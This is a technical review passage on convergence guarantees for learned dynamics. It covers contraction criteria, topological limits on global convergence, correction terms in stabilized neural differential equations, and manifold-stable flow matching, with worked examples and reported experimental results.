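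The system ẋ₁ = 0, ẋ₂ = −(2 + sin x₁)x₂ fails the stronger condition because the rate of convergence to the horizontal axis depends on x₁. All its trajectories still converge to the axis at a rate of at least 1. But two trajectories that start at height 1, one where sin x₁ = 1 and the other where sin x₁ = −1, have heights exp(−3t) and exp(−t). These heights differ by up to 0.38 as both approach zero.

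A learned correction is likely to behave like this, because its strength will vary from place to place. The state still reaches S, but the normal separation between two trajectories may grow on the way.

### Curved sets

On a curved set the normal direction changes from point to point, so no constant V describes it. Forni and Sepulchre (2012), in *A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis*, allow the split to vary with the state. They divide the possible directions at each state into "horizontal" and "vertical" ones, and count only the horizontal ones toward the length of a gap. For convergence to a curve, the normal directions would be horizontal and the direction along the curve vertical. A system is horizontally contracting if this partial length shrinks exponentially along every trajectory.

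Forni and Sepulchre assume a connected, forward-invariant region and conclude that a pseudo-distance between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially. The pseudo-distance between two states is the least horizontal movement along any path connecting them, and it may be zero even for states that are far apart. For example, a car can never move directly sideways, but it can get from any parking position to any other by driving and steering. If sideways motion were the only horizontal direction, every pseudo-distance would be zero and the theorem's conclusion would hold trivially. The theorem is useful when the vertical directions are tangent to a family of curves or surfaces, with a positive pseudo-distance between different ones. Proving that trajectories converge to one particular curve also requires showing that this curve is invariant.

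Wu and Dimarogonas (2022), in *From Partial and Horizontal Contraction to k-Contraction*, show that partial and horizontal contraction are different properties in general, and give conditions under which the partial kind implies the horizontal kind. They also work through a case in which both hold, the Andronov–Hopf oscillator:

ẋ₁ = −x₂ − x₁p,  ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂p,  with p = x₁² + x₂² − 1.

The terms without p turn the state around the origin, and the terms with p pull it toward the unit circle, where p = 0. Differentiating p gives

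ṗ = −2(x₁² + x₂²)p.

In the region where x₁² + x₂² is at least γ, with 0 < γ < 1, p therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2γt). For instance, the rate is at least 0.5 wherever the distance from the origin is at least 0.5. However, the trajectories do not converge on one another, because they all turn at one radian per unit of time. Two states a quarter-turn apart therefore remain a quarter-turn apart.

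This proof works with p rather than the distance to the circle. Since |p| is that distance multiplied by |x| + 1, which is at least 1, the distance is small whenever p is small. For other constraint functions, one has to check that a small value implies a small distance. For example, h = x₂/(1 + x₁²) is zero exactly on the horizontal axis, but it can go to zero while the distance to the axis, |x₂|, grows, if x₁ grows fast enough.

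### Periodic orbits

A system with a periodic orbit, such as a walking gait, cannot contract on a region that contains the orbit. Two states on the orbit that are half a period apart follow the same path and never meet. Manchester and Slotine (2012), in *Transverse Contraction Criteria for Existence, Stability, and Robustness of a Limit Cycle*, therefore drop the requirement for gaps along the direction of motion. In a metric M, they ask only that

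δxᵀ(Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM + 2λM)δx ≤ 0 for every δx with δxᵀMf(x) = 0,

so the inequality applies just to gaps perpendicular to the velocity, as M measures angles. If one trajectory is merely ahead of the other, slowing it down closes the gap.

Their theorem assumes a closed, bounded and path-connected region where every trajectory starting on the boundary immediately enters the interior. It concludes that all trajectories in the region converge to the same periodic orbit. The proof takes a point x* that trajectories keep returning to, and a small piece of surface through x* perpendicular to the velocity there. Each return to this surface brings two trajectories closer together, so the map from one crossing to the next is a contraction with a single fixed point, which lies on the orbit. The trajectories may also converge to an equilibrium, which counts as a trivial periodic orbit.

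The Andronov–Hopf oscillator passes this test with the Euclidean metric on the ring 0.5 ≤ x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.5, where gaps perpendicular to the velocity shrink at a rate of at least 0.3. The full contraction test fails there because gaps along the unit circle do not shrink.

Unlike partial contraction, transverse contraction can be tested without knowing the orbit in advance. This is convenient when the dynamics are uncertain, because a change in f usually moves the orbit. But because the test doesn't use the orbit, it can't show that a learned system converges to the one in the demonstrations, and a system trained to walk may pass it and still settle into a different gait from the one demonstrated.

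When the target is a known path, one can build the pull toward it into the field. Tauberschmidt, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Score Manifold*, do this for a generative model that produces videos and physical simulations as continuous motion through data space. Their ideal field is

v(x) = τ(π(x)) − λ(x − π(x)),

where π(x) is the nearest point on the path and τ is the velocity along the path at that point. The distance to the path shrinks as exp(−λt), but the guarantee covers only a tube around the path in which the nearest point is unique. A network reproduces this field with some error. If the normal part of the error is at most ε throughout a tube of radius ρ, and ε < λρ, the state stays in the tube and ends up within ε/λ of the path, unless it first passes the path's end. With λ = 5 and ρ = 0.2, for example, ε must be below 1, and an error of 0.1 leaves the state within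 0.02 of the path. As with the full-state bound, ε is the largest error, not the average.

### What topology rules out

The tube around the unit circle must exclude the centre, because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. The oscillator also fails to converge from the centre, where its velocity is zero. Whenever a circle in the plane is asymptotically stable as a set (trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it), some states in the plane do not converge to it, so a better design cannot remove the exception.

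To see why, imagine a rubber band along the circle. We can shrink the band to a point by drawing it in across the disc. If every state converged to the circle, then after some long time T the flow would carry the whole disc into a thin ring around the circle. Applying the flow for time T to each stage of the shrinking would then give a band that starts wrapped once around the ring and shrinks to a point without leaving the ring. The hole in the ring makes that impossible. *Singularity-free Guiding Vector Field for Robot Navigation* (2020) gives a formal proof along similar lines.

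The argument needs stability as well as attraction. Without stability, a flow can bring every state in the plane to the circle, for example if the circle contains an equilibrium and each state inside the disc follows a loop that ends there. Some of these trajectories start very close to the circle and move well away from it before they return. An exponential bound on the distance to the set rules this out, so the limit applies to all the contraction conditions above.

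A more general theorem concerns the basin of attraction, the set of states that converge to the target. *On topological properties of closed attractors* (2025) reviews the result that, for a smooth, closed and bounded target set without edges, the basin can be smoothly deformed into a thin tube around the set. F. W. Wilson stated this in 1967 without requiring the set to be bounded, and Lin, Yao and Cao later corrected the statement. The basin of a circle has the shape of a ring in the plane and of the inside of a doughnut in three-dimensional space, where more than one point must fail to converge to the circle. For example, if the oscillator is given a third coordinate with ẋ₃ = −x₃, every state on the vertical axis converges to the origin instead.

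The shape of the state space can also rule out global convergence to a point. *On topological properties of compact attractors on Hausdorff spaces* (2023) notes that no point on a circle can be globally asymptotically stable. A correction that turns a freely rotating joint toward one target angle must therefore fail from at least one starting angle. For example, under θ̇ = −sin θ, a joint that starts at exactly 180 degrees stays there.

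Robotics researchers encountered this problem in path following, where a guiding vector field combines motion along a path with a pull toward it. *A guiding vector field algorithm for path following control* (2016) proves that each trajectory of its field leads either to the path or to the set of critical points, where the pull vanishes. Perhaps few trajectories end at these points, but others that start nearby leave slowly. The oscillator takes about 4 time units to reach a distance of 0.5 from the origin if it starts at 0.01, and about 13 if it starts at 0.000001.

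Yao, Garcia de Marina and Cao (2020), in *Vector Field Guided Path Following Control*, avoid the exception by stretching the path along an extra dimension. The circle (cos w, sin w) becomes the helix (cos w, sin w, w), where w is a number that the controller stores and updates. The helix never closes, so the obstruction disappears, and the three-dimensional field has no zeros. At the centre of the circle, the robot heads for the point (cos w, sin w) given by the current value of w. *Flatness-Based Geometric Path Following via Guiding Vector Fields* (2026) uses the same construction for general parameterized paths. However, the robot's velocity then depends on w as well as on its position, so a policy that takes only the position as input cannot reproduce it.

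Training cannot get around the limit either. Networks with standard smooth activations define continuous vector fields with unique solutions, as do networks with rectified linear units, despite their kinks, so the rubber-band argument applies to both. The exceptional state does no harm if the robot can never be in it. For example, when demonstrations form a ring around an obstacle, the exceptional point can lie inside the obstacle, and the correction may still bring every state the robot can occupy to the ring.

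## The correction term and what it requires of the nominal dynamics

The Andronov–Hopf oscillator converges to the unit circle because its equations contain a term that pulls the state toward the circle and no term that opposes it. A learned field usually has some velocity normal to the target set. Whether a correction brings the state to the set depends on how large this velocity is on the set and how fast it grows with distance from the set.

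White, Kilbertus and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized Neural Differential Equations for Learning Dynamics with Explicit Constraints*, add a correction to neural differential equations, meaning vector fields that a network supplies in whole or in part. They describe the target set S by a constraint function g that is zero exactly on S, and use

ẋ = f(x) − γF(x)g(x).

The gain γ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the correction. With m constraints, g(x) is a list of m numbers, and the matrix F(x) converts it into a velocity. For example, if the energy E of a pendulum should stay at its initial value E₀, then g(x) = E(x) − E₀.

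Let G(x) be the Jacobian of g. When the state moves with velocity v, g changes at the rate Gv, so v is tangent to S at a point of S exactly when Gv = 0. White and colleagues mostly use the pseudoinverse F = Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹. Since GF = I, the correction by itself would make g decay as exp(−γt). This correction is the same as in *Manifold Attracting Flow Matching*, but here f keeps its normal component.

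Since the correction vanishes on S, White and colleagues conclude that, for any γ, the corrected system keeps every solution the nominal system has on S. It also keeps any errors in f on S.

The idea of a correction term comes from simulations of linked mechanical parts, where small solver errors let the joints drift apart. J. Baumgarte proposed a correction for this drift in 1972. White and colleagues adapt their theorem from a later thesis by Chin, *Stabilization methods for simulations of constrained multibody dynamics*. Chin notes that Baumgarte's parameters are hard to choose in practice and that large drifts remained in numerical experiments with the method. In mechanical simulations the engineer knows f and the correction removes only the solver's errors, but in a neural differential equation it also has to counter errors in f.

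### Proof that the state reaches the set

The proof needs two assumptions. One concerns the correction: GF must be symmetric, with all its eigenvalues at least λ₀ > 0. The pseudoinverse gives λ₀ = 1. The other concerns the nominal dynamics. Near S, there must be a constant γ₀ with

‖G(x)f(x)‖ ≤ γ₀‖g(x)‖.

This growth condition limits how fast f can change g, in proportion to how far g already is from zero.

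Now take V = ½‖g‖², which is zero on S and positive elsewhere. Along a trajectory of the corrected system,

V̇ = gᵀGẋ = gᵀGf − γgᵀGFg.

By the growth condition, the first term is at most γ₀‖g‖². By the eigenvalue condition, gᵀGFg is at least λ₀‖g‖². Together these give

V̇ ≤ −(γλ₀ − γ₀)‖g‖² = −2(γλ₀ − γ₀)V.

If γλ₀ > γ₀, it follows that

‖g(x(t))‖ ≤ exp(−(γλ₀ − γ₀)t)‖g(x(0))‖.

The rate is the strength of the correction minus the growth that f contributes. As with the oscillator, a separate check must confirm that points where g is small are close to S.

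The guarantee covers only a region around S. Suppose both conditions hold on a closed and bounded tube around S, consisting of the states with ‖g‖ ≤ r. Since ‖g‖ never increases, a trajectory that starts in the tube stays there, so the tube is forward-invariant. White and colleagues assume the growth condition "near" the set but don't give a size for the tube. Applying the theorem to a particular network requires a value of γ₀ and a tube on which it holds.

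Their theorem allows γ = γ₀/λ₀. Its assumptions place the eigenvalues strictly above λ₀, which leaves a little room, but the printed proof uses only "at least λ₀" and concludes asymptotic stability from V̇ ≤ 0. That inequality shows only that ‖g‖ does not grow. If the nominal dynamics carry the state away from S at speed 2e when it is at distance e, and the correction pulls it back at speed 2e, it stays at distance e forever. With λ₀ as the smallest eigenvalue, attraction therefore needs γλ₀ strictly above γ₀ in general. Ascher, Qin and Reich (1992), in *Stabilization of DAEs and invariant manifolds*, state an earlier version of the theorem with the strict inequality. (DAEs are differential-algebraic equations, which combine differential equations with constraints.)

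The growth condition can also be stricter than necessary. It bounds the size of Gf, but the proof uses only gᵀGf, which is negative when f itself moves the state toward S. For example, if f moves the state toward S at speed 10e, the condition gives γ₀ = 10 and requires a gain above 10, even though the state would converge to S without any correction.

The choice of F affects both λ₀ and the computation time. White and colleagues suggest F = Gᵀ as a faster alternative to the pseudoinverse when there are many constraints. In their robot-arm experiment, Gᵀ takes about a tenth as long to evaluate, but the whole corrected field runs only about 10 percent faster because evaluating the network takes most of the time. With F = Gᵀ, λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of GGᵀ, which falls to zero wherever G loses rank. For a robot arm that must hold its endpoint on a path, this happens when all its segments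 line up, because no joint can then move the endpoint outward. The pseudoinverse keeps λ₀ = 1 near such a state, but only by making the correction very large.

Baumgarte's correction can point almost along S, so a small adjustment normal to S requires a large movement along it. In an example by Ascher and colleagues with a step of 0.01, the error with this correction exceeded 10⁴⁰ at a gain of 1,000. When the correction was perpendicular to S, accuracy did not deteriorate as the gain rose.

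### Tangency and growth

On S, where g = 0, the growth condition becomes ‖Gf‖ ≤ 0, so f must be exactly tangent to S at every point. This is the invariance requirement from the flat case.

If f is tangential on S, only a few more assumptions are needed to guarantee a finite γ₀ on a thin enough tube around S: f is smooth, S is closed and bounded, and G has full rank on S. Gf is then smooth and vanishes on S, so it grows at most in proportion to the distance from S. The value of γ₀ depends on how fast the normal part of f changes as the state leaves S.

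Without smoothness, tangency may not be enough. Ascher, Chin and Reich (1994), in the published version of the 1992 paper, give a counterexample on the unit circle. A simple variant has an outward velocity equal to the cube root of the distance e, and a correction of gain k:

ė = e^(1/3) − ke.

The radial velocity is zero at e = 0, so the field is tangential on the circle. But when e is small, the cube root is much larger than ke, so any state just outside the circle moves away from it, toward e = k^(−3/2). No gain k therefore makes the circle attracting. For k = 100 the state settles only 0.001 from the circle, so the failure may be harmless in practice.

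Ascher and colleagues distinguish two ways f can be tangent to S. If g is an exact invariant, Gf = 0 both on S and near it, so γ₀ = 0 and any positive gain works. For example, the true dynamics of a frictionless pendulum conserve energy at every level, not only at E₀. If Gf = 0 only on S, the gain must exceed a threshold that depends on f.

A trained network generally satisfies neither condition. Its velocity at a point of S has some error, and ordinary training does not make the component of that error normal to S exactly zero. White and colleagues rewrite their condition as γ ≥ ‖Gf‖/(λ₀‖g‖). If Gf is not zero at some point of S, the right side grows without limit as the state approaches that point, so no finite gain satisfies the condition. Their theorem therefore applies only to an ideal network that has learned the constraint exactly.

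The training data may also provide little information about γ₀. In White and colleagues' rigid-body experiment, described below, every training state lies on the unit sphere, which is also the target set. Velocities measured on the sphere can show whether f is tangential there, but not how its normal part changes off the sphere. This is often less of a problem for conserved quantities such as energy, because trajectories with different energies provide data on both sides of a given energy surface.

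### The distance that remains

Suppose the normal error on S is small but not zero. Replace the growth condition by

‖G(x)f(x)‖ ≤ b + γ₀‖g(x)‖,

where b bounds the error on S itself. The same calculation as before, divided by ‖g‖, gives

d‖g‖/dt ≤ b − (γλ₀ − γ₀)‖g‖.

When γλ₀ > γ₀, the value of ‖g‖ therefore ends up at most

b/(γλ₀ − γ₀).

This bound has the same form as the earlier bound d/λ for a disturbance d and contraction rate λ. The denominator is smaller than γλ₀ because part of the gain goes to counteracting f. The tube on which b and γ₀ hold must also be wider than this remaining distance, or the state may leave the tube before settling.

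The unit circle makes the formula concrete. Let r be the distance from the centre and e = r − 1 the offset from the circle, positive outside and negative inside. Suppose the learned field turns the state around the centre at one radian per unit of time and also gives it a radial velocity of 2e + b. Take g = e. Its Jacobian G is the outward unit vector, so the correction is a radial velocity of −ke, where k is the gain, and

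ė = 2e + b − ke.

Here γ₀ = 2 and λ₀ = 1. For k > 2, the offset settles at b/(k − 2), which equals the bound. With b = 0.1 and k = 5, this is 0.1/3, or about 0.033. With k = 1, the equation is ė = e + 0.1, and a state that starts on the circle reaches an offset of 1 after about 2.4 time units. The error b is not the main cause of this divergence, since at k = 1 any nonzero offset grows even if b = 0.

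| Gain k | Final offset for b = 0.1 | Euler steps must be shorter than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, grows exponentially | – |
| 2 | none, grows by 0.1 per unit of time | – |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 102 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The offset depends on b as well as on the gain, so better training at states on S reduces the offset by lowering b. Halving b halves the offset. Lowering γ₀ has the most effect when k is only slightly above it. For example, at k = 2.5, reducing γ₀ from 2 to 1.5 halves the offset from 0.2 to 0.1.

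### Limits on the gain

The table suggests making k as large as possible, but solvers, sensors and speed limits set bounds on it.

The last column follows from Euler's method with a step h. Each step multiplies the difference between the offset and its final value by 1 − h(k − 2). The steps converge only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires k > 2 and h(k − 2) < 2. At h = 1/(k − 2) the offset reaches its final value in one step. Ascher and colleagues similarly conclude that a gain of 1/h is close to the best choice for the pseudoinverse and a small step. The right gain therefore depends on the solver as well as on the learned field.

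*Semi-Explicit Neural DAEs* (Pal, Edelman and Rackauckas, 2025) explains a gain of 1/h geometrically. After an ordinary Euler step to a state x̃, subtracting Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹g(x̃) moves the state back toward S. This is one step of Newton's method for solving g = 0, and it has the same effect as a correction of gain 1/h over the whole step. The stabilized equation replaces 1/h with a fixed γ. With γh = 0.1, each step removes about a tenth of the constraint error instead of nearly all of it.

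Euler's method can leave an offset even when f is exactly tangential. A state on the unit circle that moves along the tangent at speed 1 for a time h ends up about h²/2 outside the circle, which is equivalent to an outward velocity of h/2. With b = 0, k = 5 and h = 0.1, the state settles about 0.017 outside the circle. More accurate solvers leave smaller offsets.

A small offset from S does harm if the dynamics change sharply near S. Ascher and colleagues give an example in which a second variable decays to zero while the state is exactly on S but can grow when the state is slightly off it. The solver must take very small steps to keep the offset small enough to prevent this growth. A learned field could behave this way, particularly if all its training data lie on S.

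Measurement noise limits the gain in a different way. If the controller measures the offset with an error n, the correction becomes −k(e + n), which adds a velocity of −kn. For white noise of fixed intensity, the mean squared offset in the circle example is proportional to k²/(k − 2). It is smallest at k = 4 and grows almost in proportion to k when k is large.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Favors the Generalization of Neural ODEs*, found this trade-off with a related correction, which pulls a model's estimated state toward the measured one. If the learned velocity is off by at most D, they prove that the estimated state ends up within a distance of the measured one equal to D divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the gain matrix. They don't have to subtract γ₀, because they evaluate the network at the measured state rather than at the estimate. In their tests on a spiral,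 the prediction error fell as the gain rose from zero, then increased as the correction amplified noise.

A limit on the correction's speed shrinks the region from which the state can return. Suppose b = 0 in the circle example, but the correction can never exceed 1 in size. With k = 5 it reaches this limit at an offset of 0.2. Further out,

ė = 2e − 1,

which is negative only for e < 0.5. By the same reasoning on the inside, the correction works only for |e| < 0.5. A state that starts at 0.49 returns to the circle, while one that starts at 0.51 moves away at an increasing speed. Raising k does not help, because the correction is already at its limit. With b = 0.1, the outer boundary moves in from 0.5 to 0.45. In general, the limit must exceed the normal speed of the nominal dynamics at every state from which the designer expects a return.

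### Varying gains and contraction

So far, a correction strong enough to overcome f at every distance brings the state to S. It may still push neighbouring trajectories apart on the way. Take f = 0 on the real line, let S be the point 0, and let the gain fall with distance as 1/(1 + x²). Then

ẋ = −x/(1 + x²).

The velocity always points toward 0, so every trajectory converges to 0. The derivative of the velocity with respect to x is (x² − 1)/(1 + x²)², which is positive for |x| > 1. Two neighbouring states in this region move apart in ordinary distance because the one nearer to 0 moves faster. In one dimension, a small gap between two trajectories changes in proportion to their speed. The speed is about 0.099 at x = 10 and 0.5 at x = 1, so a gap between two trajectories that start near 10 is about five times as wide when they reach 1, about 52 time units later. The gap shrinks after that.

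On a bounded interval, the system still contracts if one allows overshoot. But the overshoot grows roughly as half the starting distance, so no single constant C works on the whole line. To keep gaps between trajectories from growing, the speed of the pull must increase with distance. A constant gain does this, as does any gain that falls more slowly than 1/|x|.

When S is larger than a point, contraction also depends on the motion along S. Let S be the horizontal axis of the plane, let f = (f₁, f₂) be tangential on it, and let the correction be (0, −kx₂) with constant k. The symmetric part of the corrected Jacobian is

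[[−a, q/2], [q/2, p − k]],

with −a = ∂f₁/∂x₁, p = ∂f₂/∂x₂ and q = ∂f₁/∂x₂ + ∂f₂/∂x₁. Both eigenvalues are negative exactly when

a > 0 and a(k − p) > q²/4.

The Euclidean contraction test requires this at every state with a fixed margin. For example, if a = 0.5, p = 2 and q = 3 everywhere near the axis, the test requires k > 6.5, while k > 2 is enough for trajectories to reach the axis. The extra gain compensates for the coupling q between the two directions.

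No gain can compensate for a ≤ 0, because the correction has no component along S. If two trajectories on S fail to converge, changing the metric can't help, because they are also trajectories of the corrected system.

If the gain k(x₁) varies along the axis, the correction adds −k′(x₁)x₂ to q. This extra coupling is small near S and grows with distance from it. If the gain changes by at most 10 per unit length along the axis, then at a distance of 0.1 the correction can add as much as 1 to q, which raises the gain needed in the example from 6.5 to 10.

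Conserved quantities are another obstacle to contraction. The constraint g(x) = E(x) − E₀ contains the initial energy E₀, which differs from one trajectory to another. The correction therefore pulls two pendulums with different initial energies toward different sets. It correctly keeps their energies different, because a frictionless pendulum conserves energy.

### Experiments with stabilized equations

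White and colleagues compare neural differential equations with and without the correction on five simulated systems. In the two-body problem, one body orbits another, and the correction preserves angular momentum. The rigid-body system follows the angular momentum vector of a rotating object, which must stay on a sphere. The third system is an idealized electrical converter that moves energy between two capacitors, with its total energy as the conserved quantity. The researchers trained on 40 short trajectories of each system and tested on 100 much longer ones:

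| System | Gain | Training length | Test length | Earliest divergence without correction | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-body | 8 | one orbit | 200 s | 52 s | 122 s |
| Rigid body | 32 | 15 s | 1,600 s | 342 s | 1,600 s |
| Converter | 8 | 10 s | 160 s | 19 s | 114 s |

For the rigid body, a median equal to the test length means that at least half of the uncorrected runs lasted to the end. None of the corrected models diverged in several thousand test runs, but White and colleagues count a run as divergent only when the error exceeds 1,000 times the size of the true state. If a model predicts a plausible orbit but places the planet on the wrong side of the sun, its error is still far below this threshold.

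The constraint errors remain nonzero. For the rigid body, the relative error stays around 10⁻⁴, as expected from a learned field with a small normal error. If γ₀ is small, the residual formula with γ = 32 implies a normal error of roughly 0.003, although solver error may account for part of the constraint error.

The fourth system is a planar arm with three segments, whose endpoint must move back and forth along a line. Because the constraint changes with time, the dynamics are tangential when the endpoint moves at the speed of its target. White and colleagues give the network that speed as an input. After 100 seconds, the uncorrected arm had drifted well off the line, while the corrected one still followed it.

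The fifth is a frictionless double pendulum, which is chaotic, so neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially even in the true system. No correction toward the energy surface can make long predictions of individual trajectories accurate. White and colleagues therefore also tested how well the model reproduces the share of time the pendulum spends in each part of its state space. They assumed the first arm's equation and learned the second arm's from one 60-second trajectory, then simulated ten one-hour trajectories. The match with the true distribution improved greatly as γ increased.

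Across the first three systems, they found the results insensitive to γ above about 1. They recommend trying powers of two for γ, and report that the equations become stiff at γ of around 100, meaning that ordinary solvers need very short steps. Training took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as without the correction. In the two-body test, simulation became slightly faster because the solver rejected only 1,029 trial steps at γ = 32, compared with 3,343 without the correction.

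Pal and colleagues tested the method over longer periods and found it more sensitive to the gain. They trained a robot-arm model for 5 time units and ran it for 250. At the lowest gain, γ = 0.5, the mean relative error in the state was 0.45, not much better than the 0.56 without a correction. At γ = 2 it fell to 0.0003. A threshold such as γλ₀ > γ₀ would produce a drop like this, but they did not estimate γ₀. In a two-dimensional spring system, raising the gain from 0.5 to 2 increased both the state error and the constraint error. In most of their comparisons, the correction also slowed simulation, contrary to White and colleagues' two-body result.

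Their mass-spring results show that a predicted state can be very close to the constraint set but at the wrong place along it. Conservation of energy keeps the true state on a circle, which it travels around at constant speed. With the stabilized equation, the mean squared constraint error was about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the relative state error was 0.27. Pal and colleagues' own method, which projects the state onto the circle after every step, reduced the constraint error to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the state error was 0.29, no better than before. Nearly all the remaining error is in the timing around the circle, because the learned field sets the speed and neither method corrects it. In the robot arm, by contrast, the constraint fixes two of the state's three dimensions, which leaves the learned field much less room for error.

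Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, used the stabilized equation as a baseline for new training methods. It performed well on the rigid body and was the most accurate method on the two-body problem. It failed on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, where the corrected trajectories became unstable and eventually diverged. This equation is a chaotic model of an unstable flame front, which they represent by values at 256 grid points. They explain that it is hard to find a γ that satisfies White and colleagues' stability condition throughout a long simulation of a chaotic system.

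The double pendulum is chaotic too, so chaos alone does not explain the failure. The number of uncorrected directions may matter more. The only constraint in the flame model is that the values sum to zero, and the pseudoinverse correction enforces it by adding the same amount at every grid point, which changes the state in only one of 256 directions. If the learned field is inaccurate in the other 255, the state moves into regions unlike the training data, where the normal error b may be so much larger that a gain that was sufficient at first no longer keeps the constraint error small. Janvier and Meunier did not test this explanation. They also trained each model only once, on segments of two time steps, so the failure may partly reflect how little the network had learned about longer trajectories.

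## Removing the learned dynamics from the corrected directions

The gain condition γλ₀ > γ₀ and the leftover distance b/(γλ₀ − γ₀) both arise because the learned field has a component normal to S. A designer who knows the normal directions can remove this component instead of counteracting it with the correction term, which makes b and γ₀ zero whatever the network has learned.

Deletion alone keeps states on S but doesn't bring them there. White, Büttner and colleagues (2024), in *Projected Neural Differential Equations for Learning Constrained Dynamics*, replace the learned velocity f with f − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹Gf, where G is the Jacobian of the constraint function g. Multiplying this velocity by G gives zero, so g keeps its initial value. If S is the unit circle, a state that starts 0.1 outside it stays 0.1 outside. They report constraint errors close to machine precision, but this accuracy depends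 on an accurate solver because nothing removes solver errors. With Euler's method, a step of 0.01 and a speed of 1, a state on the unit circle drifts out to a radius of about 1.41 in 100 time units.

### A prescribed normal velocity

*Manifold-Stable Flow Matching* combines the deletion with a pull toward the set. Its sampler follows

v = P w(t, x) − α(t) r(x),

where t is generation time and runs from 0 to 1. Let y be the point of S nearest to x. The offset r = x − y is perpendicular to S at y, and P keeps only the part of the network's output w that is tangential to S at y.

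As x moves, y slides along S, so the velocity of y is perpendicular to r. The tangential velocity Pw is perpendicular to r as well. Therefore

d/dt ½|r|² = rᵀ(ẋ − ẏ) = rᵀẋ = rᵀPw − α|r|² = −α|r|²,

and integration gives

|r(t)| = exp(−∫₀ᵗ α(s) ds) · |r(0)|.

The paper's theorem states this with ≤, but its proof gives equality. The network's output does not appear in the equation, so a network with random weights would bring samples to S on the same schedule as a trained one, although to the wrong places on S. In ordinary flow matching, rᵀẋ contains the learned term rᵀw. Training makes this term accurate only on average over the training paths, so a sampler with a low loss can still drift away from S.

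With a constant α, samples would stop short of S, because generation ends at t = 1. For example, α = 5 leaves 0.7 percent of the initial distance. The method therefore uses

α(t) = α₀ + β/(1 − t), with α₀ ≥ 0 and β > 0.

The integral of α grows without limit as t approaches 1, and the distance becomes

|r(t)| = exp(−α₀t)(1 − t)^β · |r(0)|.

A solver can't evaluate α at t = 1, so it stops slightly earlier, at t = 1 − δ. With α₀ = 0 and β = 1, exactly a fraction δ of the distance remains. The solver works in the variable τ = −log(1 − t) to avoid ever shorter steps near the end. Per unit of τ, the pull has strength α₀exp(−τ) + β, which never exceeds α₀ + β.

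Flow matching usually trains on straight paths x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁ from a noise sample x₀ to a data point x₁. If S is flat, the offset along such a path is (1 − t)r(0), which is the schedule given by α₀ = 0 and β = 1. In that case, the method prescribes the normal motion that an ordinary network would have to learn. If S is curved, straight paths do not follow this schedule, so the researchers construct curved paths in which the nearest point moves along S to x₁ while the offset shrinks at the prescribed rate.

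The training loss splits in the same way. If u is the target velocity and Q = I − P keeps only the normal part, then

|v − u|² = |P(w − u)|² + |Qu + αr|².

Training can reduce only the first term. The second term is zero when the training paths approach S on the prescribed schedule. In that case, the usual argument that a perfectly trained flow reproduces the data distribution still holds. When the second term isn't zero, samples still reach S, but even a perfectly trained network may distribute them wrongly along it.

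Deleting the learned normal velocity also makes full contraction easier to obtain. Let S be the horizontal axis and α a constant, so that

ẋ₁ = w₁(x₁, x₂),  ẋ₂ = −αx₂.

This is a cascade driven by x₂. By the earlier result for cascades, it contracts in some metric for every α > 0 if the motion along the axis contracts at some rate a > 0 and the coupling ∂w₁/∂x₂ has a finite upper limit. By contrast, trajectories in the earlier example with an additive correction needed a gain above 2 just to reach the axis. However, the method does not guarantee that a > 0, and contraction along S is often undesirable in a generative model because the samples have to spread out over the data.

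### When the nearest point is not unique

The theorem assumes that each state on the trajectory has a unique nearest point on S, and that this point varies smoothly with the state. If S is closed, bounded and without edges, checking this on a tube around S that contains the starting state is enough, because the trajectory's distance to S never grows.

The guarantee does not cover starting states outside such a tube, although the paper says the method works from "an arbitrary ambient prior", meaning any distribution of noise in the surrounding space. For the unit circle, the only state outside the tube is the centre, and Gaussian noise lands there with probability zero. But states near the centre are very sensitive to the network's output. At a distance of 0.01 from the centre, a tangential velocity of 1 moves the nearest point around the circle at a speed of 100, so a small error in w can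 put the sample on the wrong side of the circle.

### Sets known only from data

The demonstrations are a set of points with no equation for S, so the method fits a plane at each data point xᵢ. It subtracts xᵢ from each of its nearest neighbours and applies principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. The leading directions span a plane of any number of dimensions through xᵢ. Pᵢ keeps the part of a vector along this plane, and Qᵢ keeps the rest. The offset is then rᵢ = Qᵢ(x − xᵢ), and the sampler follows v = Pᵢw − αrᵢ for whichever plane it selects.

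The earlier proof applies unchanged to a single fixed plane. But the sampler may switch planes as the state moves, and the guarantee then depends on how it selects them. The theorem covers a sampler that always selects the plane with the smallest offset |rᵢ|. While plane i is selected, |rᵢ| shrinks at rate α. The sampler switches only to a plane whose offset is at least as small, so switching never increases the smallest offset, and it converges to zero.

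This proves convergence only to the union of the fitted planes, which extend indefinitely, so a state can converge to a plane without reaching the data. In the paper's test case, the data lie on part of the ellipse (2cos φ, sin φ), and the fitted planes are lines almost tangent to it. The point (2, 1) is about 0.56 from the ellipse, but it lies almost exactly on the fitted line that touches the ellipse at (2, 0). Under the smallest-offset rule, the pull there is practically zero, and only the network could bring the state to the ellipse. Two tangent lines pass through every point outside an ellipse, so with 800 fitted lines, most starting points outside it are already close to one.

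The experiment instead used the plane whose data point was nearest to the state. At (2, 1), this gives a line that touches the ellipse near (1.67, 0.55), and the pull points toward the ellipse. This rule is more sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the offset can jump upward when the sampler switches planes.

### Results on the ellipse and two robot tasks

Over 700 samples, the mean final distance to the selected line was 1.10 × 10⁻⁶. The initial distances were of order 1 and the solver stopped at δ = 10⁻⁶, so the schedule alone would produce an error of about this size. The result confirms that the sampler follows its schedule but does not show how well the network learned. The quantity |(x₁/2)² + x₂² − 1|, which is zero on the ellipse, averaged 9.74 × 10⁻⁵, much larger than the distance to the lines because the lines only approximate the curve.

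The two robot tasks compare the method with ordinary flow matching, using networks of the same size in simulation:

| Task | Ordinary flow matching | Manifold-stable flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T with disturbances | 37 of 50 (74%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Robomimic Square | 30 of 50 (60%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |

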